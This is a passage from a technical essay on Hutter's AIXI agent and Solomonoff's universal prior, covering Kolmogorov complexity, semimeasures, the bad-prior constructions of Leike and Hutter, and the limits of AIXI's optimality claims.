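The sum is over all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A ten-bit program has weight 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024, which is the probability that ten fair coin tosses produce exactly its bits. To avoid double counting, the sum includes only the part of each program that the machine reads before it finishes printing x.

The probability that the next bit is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x). Suppose that the output so far is ten 0s. On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs would fit, but in this invented example there are only three:

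| Program | Length in bits | Relative weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 for ever | 5 | 1,024 | 0 |
| Print ten 0s, then 1s for ever | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| Copy the rest of the program to the output | 5 + 10 | 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

The probability that the next bit is 1 is (8 + 0.5)/1,033, or about 0.8 per cent. The simplest explanation has most of the weight, but the others keep some. Leike describes this as combining Ockham's razor, which favours simple explanations, with Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits the evidence.

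The copying program also shows how a deterministic machine can represent chance. It needs n + 5 bits to print any string of n bits, so it gives all strings of that length the same weight, as a fair coin would.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The function K in the universal discount is Kolmogorov complexity, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the string x. A string of a million 0s has low complexity because a short program can print it. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are too few short programs to print most strings of that length. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

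No program can compute K exactly, because we can't in general tell whether a short program that is still running will ever print x. But we can get better and better upper bounds by running all short programs side by side and noting which ones print x.

The shortest program for x contributes the term 2^(−K(x)) to Solomonoff's sum, so ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)). This bound limits the number of mistakes a predictor using ξ can make. Suppose that a program of K bits prints an infinite sequence, and that we always bet on the bit that ξ makes more likely. The probability that ξ gives to the sequence so far never falls below 2^(−K). When we bet wrongly, ξ gave the actual bit a probability of at most one half, so each wrong bet at least halves the probability of the sequence so far. We can therefore lose at most K bets.

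Solomonoff proved a similar result for random sequences in 1978. Let μ be the true probabilities and K(μ) the length of the shortest program that computes them. If we square the difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ give to the next bit in each cycle, the expected sum of these squares over all cycles is at most about 0.35 · K(μ), plus a constant. If K(μ) is 1,000 and we ignore the constant, the two probabilities differ by more than 0.1 in at most about 34,700 cycles on average.

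In another sense, convergence is slow. Leike notes that on a computable sequence, the probability that the next bit will break the pattern falls to zero more slowly than any computable function that approaches zero. After a long run of 0s, some programs that fit the evidence will switch to 1s at a later cycle. If that cycle's number is simple, such as a large power of ten, the program is short and keeps a noticeable weight.

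The predictor also works for some sequences that no program on its list describes. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is a number that no program can compute. The list doesn't describe this coin exactly, but it includes coins with every rational chance of heads, some of them arbitrarily close to the real one. Leike shows that the predictor's errors about the next toss then become negligible, except in a share of cycles that shrinks to zero.

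### From predictions to actions

To turn the predictor into an agent, Hutter has each program q represent an environment that reads an action in each cycle and then prints a percept. The program's weight is still 2^(−ℓ(q)). The mixture's probability of a sequence of percepts, given the actions, is the total weight of all programs that respond to those actions with those percepts.

Putting this mixture into expectimax gives the AIXI equation. In cycle k, the agent performs the action

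aₖ = arg maxₐₖ Σₑₖ maxₐₖ₊₁ Σₑₖ₊₁ … maxₐₘ Σₑₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum is over all programs q that respond to the actions a₁…aₘ with the percepts e₁…eₘ.

| Part of the equation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| arg maxₐₖ | Choose the action with the highest value |
| Σₑₖ | Add up over the percepts that could follow it |
| maxₐₖ₊₁ Σₑₖ₊₁ … maxₐₘ Σₑₘ | Assume the best action after each percept, up to the end of the lifetime |
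| rₖ + … + rₘ | The total reward still to come |
| Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) | The weight of all programs that would produce this run of percepts |

The first k − 1 actions and percepts have already occurred, so the last sum excludes any program that contradicts them. The agent learns through this exclusion, so the equation has no separate step for learning. Bayes' rule would also divide the remaining weights by their total, but this doesn't change which action is best.

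One can instead list the environments and give each one, ν, the weight 2^(−K(ν)). *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the two definitions as equivalent, though not necessarily equal. Researchers still build on this prior. For example, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies it to programs for whole universes that include the agent.

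### Accurate predictions, but only for the actions taken

If the true environment μ is computable, the mixture's predictions become accurate as the agent gains experience. With probability 1,

ξ(eₖ | a₁e₁…aₖ₋₁eₖ₋₁aₖ) − μ(eₖ | a₁e₁…aₖ₋₁eₖ₋₁aₖ) → 0 as k grows.

The proof is the same as for Solomonoff's predictor, because the actions, which Hutter calls "pure spectators", appear as conditions in both probabilities, and the argument works for any actions.

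But aₖ is the action the agent actually takes. In the training example, an agent that always earns will come to predict its reward of 1 almost perfectly, but it may remain completely wrong about what would happen if it trained, since none of its percepts depend on that. Leike's corresponding result for values is that the agent's estimate of a policy's value approaches the true value while the agent follows that policy.

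To choose well, the agent also needs accurate predictions for the actions it rejects. Hutter recognised this problem and looked for environments where it doesn't arise. He calls an environment uniform if the prediction error for any other action is at most a fixed multiple of the error for the action taken. In such an environment, if the agent learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, its predictions for the other actions also become accurate. He conceded that some relevant environments aren't uniform.

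### Where some of the probability goes

Some programs print a few percepts and then calculate for ever without printing another. Such a program adds to the probability of the history so far but not to the probability of any continuation. For Solomonoff's prior, this means that

ξ(x) ≥ ξ(x0) + ξ(x1),

and the two sides needn't be equal. A probability assignment with this property is a semimeasure.

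Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can identify all the programs that get stuck, so the problem can't be solved by removing them. Solomonoff rescaled the probabilities of the next bit so that they add up to one, which sometimes improves the predictions. For example, suppose that every second bit repeats the bit before it, while the others follow no computable rule. Leike cites a 2011 result that the rescaled prior learns to predict the repeated bits in such sequences, but the original prior may not. However, Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability, let alone one that keeps the prior approximable from below by a program.

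If we leave the prior as it is, we have to decide what the missing probability means. Suppose a source prints nothing with probability 1/2 and otherwise prints fair coin tosses. The first bit is then 0 or 1 with probability 1/4 each, and the remaining 1/2 is missing.

The usual interpretation is that the sequence may end, which for an agent means death. The agent keeps the rewards it has already received and gets nothing more. This interpretation gives the recursive value function, in which each reward is weighted by the probability that the interaction lasts long enough for the agent to receive it.

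Wyeth and Hutter propose that the missing probability could instead represent total ignorance, meaning that something will happen but the agent has no idea what. In the coin example, the missing half could belong to either bit, so the probability of a 0 could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, rather than a single one.

They value a policy on this reading by a Choquet integral, a generalisation of the expected value to probabilities that don't add up. If f is the total discounted reward and is never negative, the integral is

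∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 upwards.

For ordinary probabilities, this is another way to write the expected value. For a semimeasure of the kind used here, if f is bounded, it equals the lowest expected value under any distribution in the credal set. The agent therefore assumes the worst about whatever it doesn't know. If it gets a reward of 1 when the first bit is 1 and 0 otherwise, the integral is 1/4, because in the worst case all of the missing probability, 1/2, goes to a first bit of 0.

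Death gives the same 1/4. More generally, Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral equals the recursive value function whenever rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, which is worth the same as death.

The two can differ if 0 isn't a possible reward. In an example from the same paper, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it there is a 1/2 chance that the environment stops before giving the reward. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. On the death reading, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. On the ignorance reading, the worst that can follow a stop is a reward of 1 in every cycle. This adds 2/3 to the value of action 2, for a total of 4/3, so the agent should now prefer action 2.

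The interpretations differ more when rewards are negative. If every reward is negative, an agent that interprets the missing probability as death has a reason to seek death, because it ends the agent's losses. Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied such suicidal agents in 2016. An agent that values policies by the Choquet integral has no reason to seek death, because it expects the worst possible reward to continue for ever instead.

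The AIXI equation gives a third value because it leaves out every future in which the environment stops before cycle m, as does the single expectimax formula discussed earlier. Leike mostly uses the recursive value function instead, which Wyeth and Hutter took as their starting point.

They know of no strong argument that the missing probability usually corresponds to a chance of death, and they admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. If the true environment never stops, ξ approaches μ along the history the agent follows, so the missing probability shrinks to zero there. It need not shrink for untried actions, so how it is interpreted can still affect whether the agent ever tries them.

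### Does the choice of machine matter?

As with the universal discount, program lengths depend on the programming language, which here is the universal machine. In 2003, Hutter wrote that AIXI depends only slightly on the machine, because the lengths are fixed up to an additive constant.

By the invariance theorem, if a c-bit compiler lets machine U run every program written for machine V, then a string's Kolmogorov complexity on U exceeds its complexity on V by at most the constant c. Changing the machine from V to U likewise raises the upper bound on the number of wrong predictions by at most c.

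Even a few bits can matter a great deal for an agent. In the training example, suppose the only candidates are world A, where training works, and world B, where it never does. On one machine, the program for A is ten bits longer than the program for B, so A's prior weight is 1/1,025. By the rule from the previous section, the agent should then train only if its lifetime is at least 1,368 cycles. On another machine, the program for A is ten bits shorter, and a lifetime of three cycles is enough.

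If A is the true world, an agent with a lifetime of 1,367 cycles on the first machine earns in every cycle, for a total of 1,367. An agent that knew A was the true world would collect about 3,400 on average. The first agent never trains, so experience never corrects it. Leike and Hutter use much more extreme examples to show that AIXI can have no invariance theorem.

### The indifference prior

For an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m cycles, Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine on which every policy is optimal.

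Start with an ordinary universal machine U. The new machine U′ reads the first m bits of its program as a mask s and runs the remaining program p on U. But it flips the agent's action in each cycle where the mask has a 1:

U′(s p, a₁…aₜ) = U(p, a₁…aₜ xor s₁…sₜ)

After cycle m, it passes on the actions unchanged. U′ is still universal, because a mask of m zeros makes it behave exactly like U.

All masks have the same length, so they all have the same weight. Suppose that m = 2 and the agent takes action 0 and then action 1. The four masks 00, 01, 10 and 11 turn this sequence into 01, 00, 11 and 10. If the agent takes action 1 twice instead, the masks give 11, 10, 01 and 00. In both cases, U receives each of the four sequences with the same weight, so the mixture gives the percepts the same probabilities whichever actions the agent takes. Rewards are part of the percepts, so no action is better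 than any other, and the agent's choice depends only on how it breaks ties. With more than two actions, the same proof works if the mask rotates the list of actions instead of flipping them.

The agent can't learn to compensate for the mask before cycle m, because each cycle has its own bit in it. Discovering how U′ changed one action gives the agent no information about how it will change the next.

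Leike and Hutter point out that the theorem fails if we increase the agent's lifetime but keep the same machine. From cycle m + 1 onwards, the mask no longer changes the actions, so the agent again has reasons to prefer some to others. To make a longer-lived agent indifferent throughout its life, we would need a new machine with a longer mask.

A longer lifetime doesn't make the first m actions less arbitrary, though. Because of the averaging over masks, these actions have no effect on any later percepts either, according to the mixture. With a mask of 100 bits and a lifetime of 1,000 cycles, the agent still acts arbitrarily for the first 100 cycles. If one of those actions leads to hell, the agent cannot escape in the remaining 900.

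Solomonoff's predictor has a similar weakness. If the machine's shortest program is longer than m bits, the limit on wrong bets is also more than m, so it guarantees nothing about the first m predictions. But the predictor still makes only finitely many wrong bets on a computable sequence.

### The dogmatic prior

The second construction from Leike and Hutter also works for infinite lifetimes. It makes the agent follow any computable policy π we choose, as long as π is expected to earn more than a tiny reward.

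The construction uses an environment ν that behaves exactly like the original universal mixture ξ while the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives a reward of 0 in that cycle and in every later one. The new prior gives this threat far more weight than ξ:

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

Here ε is a small positive number. The new mixture gives every computable environment some weight because ξ does, so it is also universal.

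While the agent follows π, each percept has the same probability under ν as under ξ. The percepts therefore never change the relative weights of ν and ξ, which remain 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε) when rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and values are normalised to the same range. If the agent follows π, it expects the same value as under ξ, since the threat is never carried out. If it deviates, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it expects at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π is therefore the only optimal choice whenever its expected value is greater than ε.

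In the previous section's example, the first slot machine pays 0.6 every time and the second pays either 1 every time or nothing. If π is "always play the first machine" and ε = 0.01, the agent expects about 0.6 from the first machine once it knows what that machine pays, and less than 0.01 if it tries the second. It therefore never tries the second machine, unlike the agent in the previous section.

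AIXI can fail at prediction tasks in the same way. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy π that gets only every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for this π, AIXI also predicts only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that counts only its next reward succeeds at sequence prediction, because once it has learned that π's next guess is almost certainly wrong, it expects to lose almost no reward by deviating from π.

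If the expected reward from following π ever falls too low and the agent deviates, the first positive reward afterwards refutes ν. The weight of ν then falls to zero, and the agent plans with ξ from then on.

### The Gödel prior

Leike adds a third construction for AIXItl, Hutter's version of AIXI with limited computing time. AIXItl searches for programs that output actions and estimates of their value, rather than evaluating all policies itself. It keeps only the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate this value. In each cycle, it follows the remaining program with the highest estimate.

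The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Leike's machine exploits this by searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic while it runs each program. If it finds one, it outputs a claimed value of 2, although the highest possible value is 1. Otherwise, it behaves like an ordinary machine.

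If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never finds anything, and the two machines behave identically. But to prove that any program never overestimates its value on Leike's machine, one would have to prove that the search never succeeds, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. AIXItl therefore accepts no programs and can't act, no matter how much time or how long a proof we allow. AIXI is unaffected because it doesn't rely on proofs.

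### Are these machines too contrived to matter?

Leike and Hutter agree that one should regard the machines behind their constructions as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to answer this by imagining a process that moves at random between universal machines and favours moves that need only a short compiler. If the proportion of time spent on each machine became stable, these proportions would show which machines other machines can easily simulate. He found that no such stable proportions exist.

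Another idea is to choose a reference machine and accept only machines with short compilers to and from it. But one then has to justify the choice of reference machine. Leike also gives upper limits for the compilers that his three machines need:

| Prior | Bits to run the bad machine on the ordinary one | Bits to run the ordinary machine on the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
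| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + a constant | 0 |

The test works against the indifference prior if the lifetime is long, because the compiler in the last column may then need millions of bits. It works badly against the dogmatic prior, because that compiler needs only 7 bits when ε = 0.01 and 20 bits when ε is one millionth. The compiler in the other direction is also short if π is a simple policy, such as always doing nothing.

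The constructions prove only that bad machines exist. They don't show that a machine based on an ordinary programming language would be bad, but no general theorem rules that out.

### Do constants limit the damage?

The invariance theorem also applies to the dogmatic machine. A seven-bit compiler raises the limit on a predictor's wrong bets by seven, but it can prevent an agent from ever trying a second slot machine.

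A predictor sees the correct answer after every bet, so each mistake reduces the weight of the programs that caused it. But an agent sees only the result of the action it chose. If a false belief stops it from choosing an action, it never receives the percept that would refute the belief. The constant limits how much evidence the agent would need to overcome its prior, but doesn't ensure that the agent receives that evidence.

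### Can the designer supply experience?

Hutter suggested that very weak guarantees for AIXI become useful if its first percepts contain enough information about the environment, in any form. The true environment then has a short description given the history, even if its original description was long. A designer could perhaps overcome a bad prior this way, for instance by giving the agent a manual to read.

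This works for the ten-bit bias in the training example. If the designer makes the agent train until it succeeds once, the weight of world A rises from 1/1,025 to 1.

Giving the agent a manual doesn't correct the dogmatic prior if the agent follows π while reading it. Meanwhile, the environment ν imitates ξ exactly, so both give the manual's text the same probability. Reading it therefore leaves the relative weights of ν and ξ unchanged, even if the text says that deviating from π is safe.

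The designer could instead override the agent for a few cycles and make it deviate from π. A single positive reward afterwards would remove the threat. But another dogmatic prior could attach the threat to deviating from a policy that matches the designer's choices during training and follows π afterwards. Training would then leave the threat intact, and such a universal prior exists for any computable training schedule, however long.

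## In what sense is the resulting agent the best possible learner?

In 2003, Hutter called a learner universally optimal if it can learn any learnable task without knowing the environment beforehand, and if no other program can learn significantly faster, measured in cycles of interaction. His main claim about AIXI was "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal". He had no proof, and he admitted that the claim still needed a more precise meaning.

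He took his standard from prediction, where not knowing μ costs little. Suppose that each prediction brings a loss between 0 and 1, and let L be the expected total loss of a predictor that knows μ. Ignoring a constant, a predictor that uses Solomonoff's mixture has an expected total loss that is higher by at most

2 ln 2 · K(μ) + 2√(L · ln 2 · K(μ)).

L can't exceed the number of predictions, so if K(μ) is 1,000, the extra loss averages at most 0.054 per prediction over the first million predictions and at most 0.0053 over the first hundred million.

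Hutter found that no similar guarantee is possible for agents. No learner, including AIXI, can be guaranteed to soon collect almost as much reward per cycle as AIμ, whichever computable environment is the true one.

### What no learner can do

In Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, an agent with a lifetime of m cycles collects one of these totals:

| First action | If action 0 leads to heaven | If action 1 leads to heaven |
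|---|---|---|
| 0 | m | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | m |

An agent that knows the environment always collects m. Whichever action a learner chooses, it collects nothing in one of the two environments. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it expects m/2 in each environment, which is m/2 less than the agent that knows the environment collects. The shortfall per cycle doesn't shrink as the lifetime grows.

Both environments are also simple enough to describe in a program of a few lines, so K(μ) is small. A small K(μ) guarantees a small loss for a predictor, but here the agent's loss can be as large as its lifetime allows.

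An agent can also lose a lot of reward through mistakes it can recover from. Hutter's other example has many possible actions, exactly one of which is correct. The correct action gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, and all others give 0. A safe with a code of 20 binary digits would be such a case, with 1,048,576 possible codes. Whatever order the agent tries them in, one code comes last, and if that is the right one, the agent makes 1,048,575 errors.

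Hutter considers only correct actions that have no description much shorter than themselves. There are still about as many of these as there are actions, so the number of errors can reach the order of 2^K(μ). A predictor would make at most about 20 errors on a sequence as complex as this code, because it learns far more from a wrong bet than the agent learns from trying a wrong code, which rules out only that code. With a code of 100 digits, the limit of 2¹⁰⁰ errors guarantees nothing within the 2³² cycles that Hutter imagines for the agent's life. Even if the agent tried a new code in every cycle, it would almost certainly never open the safe.

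Hutter concludes that these failures are not specific to AIXI, because no agent could avoid them without knowing μ in advance. That is right for these two examples, but it doesn't show that AIXI does as well as possible elsewhere. Consider an agent that predicts a sequence of bits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. The reward always reveals the correct bit, so an agent could copy Solomonoff's predictor and make only about K errors. For AIXI, Hutter could prove only an upper bound of order 2^K errors, and only for a horizon of one cycle. The bound is this large because his proof shows only that each error eliminates at least one program. He had "the strong feeling (but only weak arguments)" that AIXI does much better.

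Hutter also proposed a more lenient criterion, which judges the agent by how often it still makes wrong decisions after a long time. Under this criterion, choosing hell counts as one wrong decision rather than m lost rewards.

### The highest average

Although no policy can be best in every environment, AIXI is by definition best on average, since it maximises expected reward under the universal prior.

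Hutter turned this property into an ordering of policies by intelligence. Policy π is at least as intelligent as policy π′ if, after every possible history, π's expected reward from then on in the mixture ξ is at least as high as that of π′. If a history contains actions that one of the policies would never have taken, Hutter replaces that policy's past actions with the ones in the history and leaves its later choices unchanged. AIXI ranks highest because it maximises this expected reward after every history. The ordering can't rank every pair, because one policy may do better after some histories and worse after others.

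In 2007, Legg and Hutter replaced the ordering with a single score. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

The sum, a weighted average over all computable environments ν, is the policy's value in the mixture, V(π, ξ), which AIXI maximises. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), describes the measure as another characterisation of Hutter's ordering, but the two aren't quite equivalent. A policy that ranks above another in the ordering also scores at least as high, but a higher score doesn't imply a higher rank, because the score depends only on what the agent can expect before its first cycle.

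Leike and Hutter point out that if values lie between 0 and 1, no policy scores exactly 0 or 1. This is because one computable environment always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, whatever the agent does. An agent that plans as carefully as AIXI but minimises its reward gets the lowest score. Scoring that badly is as hard as scoring well, because replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns one task into the other.

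A policy can score almost as well as AIXI without being able to learn. If the agent discounts geometrically with γ = 0.95, a table that lists AIXI's action for every history in the first 90 cycles scores within 0.01 of AIXI, because later cycles carry less than 1 per cent of the weight. Even with only two possible percepts, the table would need 2⁹⁰ − 1 entries, and no general procedure could fill it in because AIXI is incomputable. Still, the score doesn't measure whether an agent looks up its actions or works them out.

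Researchers still use the Legg–Hutter score. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to place machine intelligence on a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI, the theoretical endpoint. Hutter and Legg are among the report's fourteen authors. The report explains "the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal": no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, although AIXI doesn't obtain the highest reward in every environment.

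This is a much weaker claim than the one Hutter made in 2003. It doesn't imply that AIXI learns any particular task quickly, or at all. Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a given set of benchmarks. They expect AIXI to overtake it only as the set grows towards all computable tasks, and only if AIXI has seen the same training data. They also mention the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours, but they say that counting only tasks of human interest would invalidate many of the guarantees.

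### No policy is better everywhere

Hutter also proved in 2002 that every Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto-optimal if the prior gives each candidate environment a positive weight. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition contains no prior, so the result seems to avoid the dependence on weights.

To prove this, suppose that some policy π did at least as well as the Bayes-optimal policy π* in every candidate, and better in one. Since all the weights are positive, π would have the higher weighted average:

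Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν) > Σ w(ν) · V(π*, ν)

These averages are the values of the two policies in the mixture, so π would have a higher value in the mixture than π*. But π* has the highest value there by definition, so no such π exists.

In the training example with a lifetime of five cycles, we can compare three policies:

| Policy | World A: training can work | World B: training never works |
|---|---|---|
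| Always earn | 5 | 5 |
| Train once, then earn | 7 | 4 |
| Earn once, train once, then earn | 6.25 | 4 |

The third policy isn't Pareto-optimal, because the second does better in world A and equally well in world B. Anyone who considers only these two worlds should reject the third policy, whatever probabilities they assign to the worlds.

Neither of the first two policies dominates the other, so the agent can't use Pareto-optimality to choose between them. It needs to use its prior, and should train if world A's weight w is above 1/3 and earn if it is below.

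Hutter regarded Pareto-optimality as necessary for an optimal agent but not sufficient. Even if a policy is Pareto-optimal, another might do much better in many environments and slightly worse in a few, and we might well prefer that one. He therefore proved that the Bayes-optimal policy has a stronger property, balanced Pareto-optimality, which means that if we replace it with any other policy, the total gains never exceed the total losses when both are weighted by the prior.

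If the other policy does worse in only one environment λ, its gain in any other environment η is therefore at most

(w(λ) / w(η)) · (loss in λ).

When w = 0.25, always earning is Bayes-optimal. Switching to one attempt at training loses 1 in world B, so it can gain at most 0.75/0.25 · 1 = 3 in world A, and it gains 2. At w = 1/3, the limit is 2, so the agent is indifferent between the two policies.

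Under the universal prior, the bound is weak in complex environments. If η needs a program ten bits longer than λ does, λ's weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times η's. A policy that scores 0.001 less than AIXI in λ could then score up to 1.024 more in η without contradicting the theorem, which is no restriction because values lie between 0 and 1. AIXI can therefore give up almost all the value available in a complex environment for a tiny gain in a simpler one and still be balanced Pareto-optimal.

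### Every policy is Pareto-optimal

In 2008, Legg counted Pareto-optimality among the strongest known results for a completely general agent. In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

For example, when worlds A and B are the only candidates, the policy that trains first dominates the one that earns once before it trains. But it no longer does if we add a third environment, in which the agent receives the highest reward for ever if its first action is "earn" and 0 for ever if it is "train". There, the policy that trains first gets nothing, while the one that earns first always gets the highest reward.

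The same argument works for any policy π and any rival that supposedly dominates it. If the rival does better in some environment, the two policies must act differently after some history that both can produce. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that first returns the percepts in this history, whatever the agent does. It then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever otherwise. π does better than the rival in this environment, so the rival doesn't dominate it.

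The proof requires that rewards of 0 and 1 be possible and that some discount weight remain when the two policies first choose different actions. The second condition always holds, since otherwise the rival policy couldn't do better in any environment. The environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action of π.

The class of candidates matters more. The theorem also holds for the class of all partially observable Markov decision processes with finitely many states, because the environments in the proof need only finitely many states. It doesn't hold for a class that contains only worlds A and B, and the proof doesn't work for classes in which the agent can recover from any mistake, because the added environment punishes a single action for ever. But Hutter's problem includes environments with irreversible mistakes, so Pareto-optimality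 is no argument for AIXI there.

Pareto-optimality is trivial in this class because it ignores the weights. An environment invented to defend one bad policy counts as much as any other, however improbable it is. Balanced Pareto-optimality avoids this by giving such environments little weight, but that makes it depend on the prior again. A policy is balanced Pareto-optimal exactly when it has the highest Legg–Hutter score, so calling a policy balanced Pareto-optimal repeats the claim that it has the highest average.

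That claim is true for any universal prior, but which policy is best depends on the prior. Leike and Hutter show this with another version of heaven and hell. They take AIXI with an ordinary universal machine, note its first action, and construct an environment in which this action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. A new universal prior can give this environment weight 0.99 and share the remaining 0.01 among all computable environments. Under the new prior, the original AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

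With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original measure. Under some universal prior, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. Leike and Hutter conclude that all of AIXI's remaining optimality properties are either trivial or subjective, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of universal machine.

### Is AIXI optimal by construction?

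Hutter had already suggested in 2003 that AIXI, like Gittins's solution to the bandit problem, could count as optimal by construction and so may not need an optimality theorem. Theorems comparing AIXI with AIμ would then only measure how much harder it is to act when μ is unknown. On this view, the Bayes-optimal agent's loss of 0.875 in the training example is due to its not knowing which world it is in, rather than to bad reasoning.

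An obvious objection is that every Bayes-optimal agent is optimal in this sense by construction, however strange its prior. In the earlier example, one slot machine pays 0.6 in every cycle and the other either always pays 1 or never pays. With ten cycles left and a probability q that the second machine pays, trying it first has an expected value of 10q + 5.4(1 − q). This is more than the 6 guaranteed by the first machine if q is above about 0.13. A gambler who starts with q = 0.5 therefore tries the second machine, while one who starts with q = 0.1 never does. Both count as optimal, even if the second machine would have paid 1 every time.

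Still, the construction adds to the prior a rule for how an agent with given beliefs should plan. Thompson sampling and the shortcut that ignores future learning can both give a lower expected reward than this rule, calculated from the agent's own beliefs. That counts as a mistake whether or not the beliefs are right.

For AIXI, though, the test excludes no policy until someone fixes the prior by choosing a universal machine. Leike and Hutter prove that if the agent's lifetime is finite, then for every policy there is a universal prior under which that policy's action is the only optimal one after every history it can reach.

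The analogy with bandits is weakest on the choice of prior. In a bandit problem, the only unknowns are a few payout probabilities, and treating all values between 0 and 1 alike is at least natural. Even so, Hutter concedes that Laplace's rule, the formula for the chance of another win that follows from this uniform prior, is more controversial than Gittins's solution. For AIXI, he replaces the uniform prior with one based on Ockham's razor, but which environments count as simple depends on the choice of machine. Gittins could also take the prior as given, whereas Hutter set out to say how to act in an unknown environment, so his prior is part of his solution and needs its own defence.

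Hutter recognized that he had not proved that his ordering reliably measures intelligence. He wrote that such a proof would also show that AIXI is universally optimal, and that he firmly believed the ordering was right. Nobody has proved it since, and the 2015 results make it hard to see how a proof could hold for every universal machine, because changing the machine can move a policy from near the top of the ordering to near the bottom.

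Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, though they note that researchers often consider it irrelevant in the limit. As a possible remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal agent on it. The agent's prior would then depend less on an arbitrary machine and more on experience of our world, but somebody would still have to decide which sources are interesting.

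## Does the agent end up acting optimally?

An agent with a poor prior may act badly at first but still learn to act well. If AIXI always ended up doing as well as an agent that knew the environment, the choice of universal machine would matter only for a while. In 2002, Hutter proved such a guarantee for many classes of environments, but not for the class of all computable ones.

### If any policy can learn, the Bayes-optimal policy can

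Hutter calls a policy self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward per cycle approaches the best possible average as the lifetime grows, whichever environment in the class is the true one. (Strictly, this is a property of a series of policies, one for each lifetime.) He proved that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is too.

The proof compares losses. Let L(π, ν) be the amount by which policy π falls short of the best policy for environment ν. Write π* for the Bayes-optimal policy and π′ for a self-optimising rival. Then:

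w(μ) · L(π*, μ) ≤ Σ w(ν) · L(π*, ν) ≤ Σ w(ν) · L(π′, ν)

The first step holds because no loss is negative, so one term of the sum can't exceed the whole. The second holds because π* has the highest weighted average value, and so the lowest weighted average loss. Dividing by w(μ) gives an upper bound on the Bayes-optimal policy's loss in the true environment. If the rival policy's loss per cycle shrinks to zero in every environment, so does this bound.

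The prior affects only how quickly the Bayes-optimal policy approaches optimal performance. If the true environment has a prior weight of 1/1,025 and the rival policy loses 0.0001 per cycle on average, the Bayes-optimal policy loses at most about 0.1 per cycle.

Hutter applied the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes, which he defines as those where some policy visits every state infinitely often. Bandits and classification tasks are special cases. He compared the agent with a crude policy that acts at random for about m^(2/3) of its m cycles, estimates the transition probabilities, and then acts optimally for those estimates. If m is a million, it experiments for 10,000 cycles, or 1 per cent of the total, and its estimates are accurate to about 1 per cent, up to a factor that depends on the process. Hutter adds that some partially observable processes, repeated games and prediction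 problems also have self-optimising policies.

No policy does well in every computable environment, because the class contains heaven-and-hell pairs, and every policy does badly in at least one environment of each pair. The theorem requires a policy that does well across the whole class, so it gives AIXI no guarantee for the class of all computable environments.

### Why bandits need a growing horizon

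Hutter also proved a version for discounted rewards, where the value from cycle k onwards must approach the best possible value as k grows. For ergodic Markov decision processes, he requires the ratio γₖ₊₁/γₖ to approach 1, which makes the effective horizon grow without limit. Quadratic discounting meets this condition, but geometric discounting doesn't.

In an invented bandit problem, the agent chooses between two machines. The first always pays 0.6. The second is either good, and pays 1 with probability 0.8, or broken, and never pays. The agent initially considers both equally likely. One win proves that the second machine is good. After one, two and three losses, the probability that it is good falls to 1/6, 1/26 and 1/126.

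With geometric discounting and γ = 0.95, another try is worthwhile only if this probability is above 0.156, so the agent gives up after two losses. A good machine produces two losses in a row 4 per cent of the time, and the agent then collects 0.6 per cycle for ever instead of the 0.8 it could have averaged.

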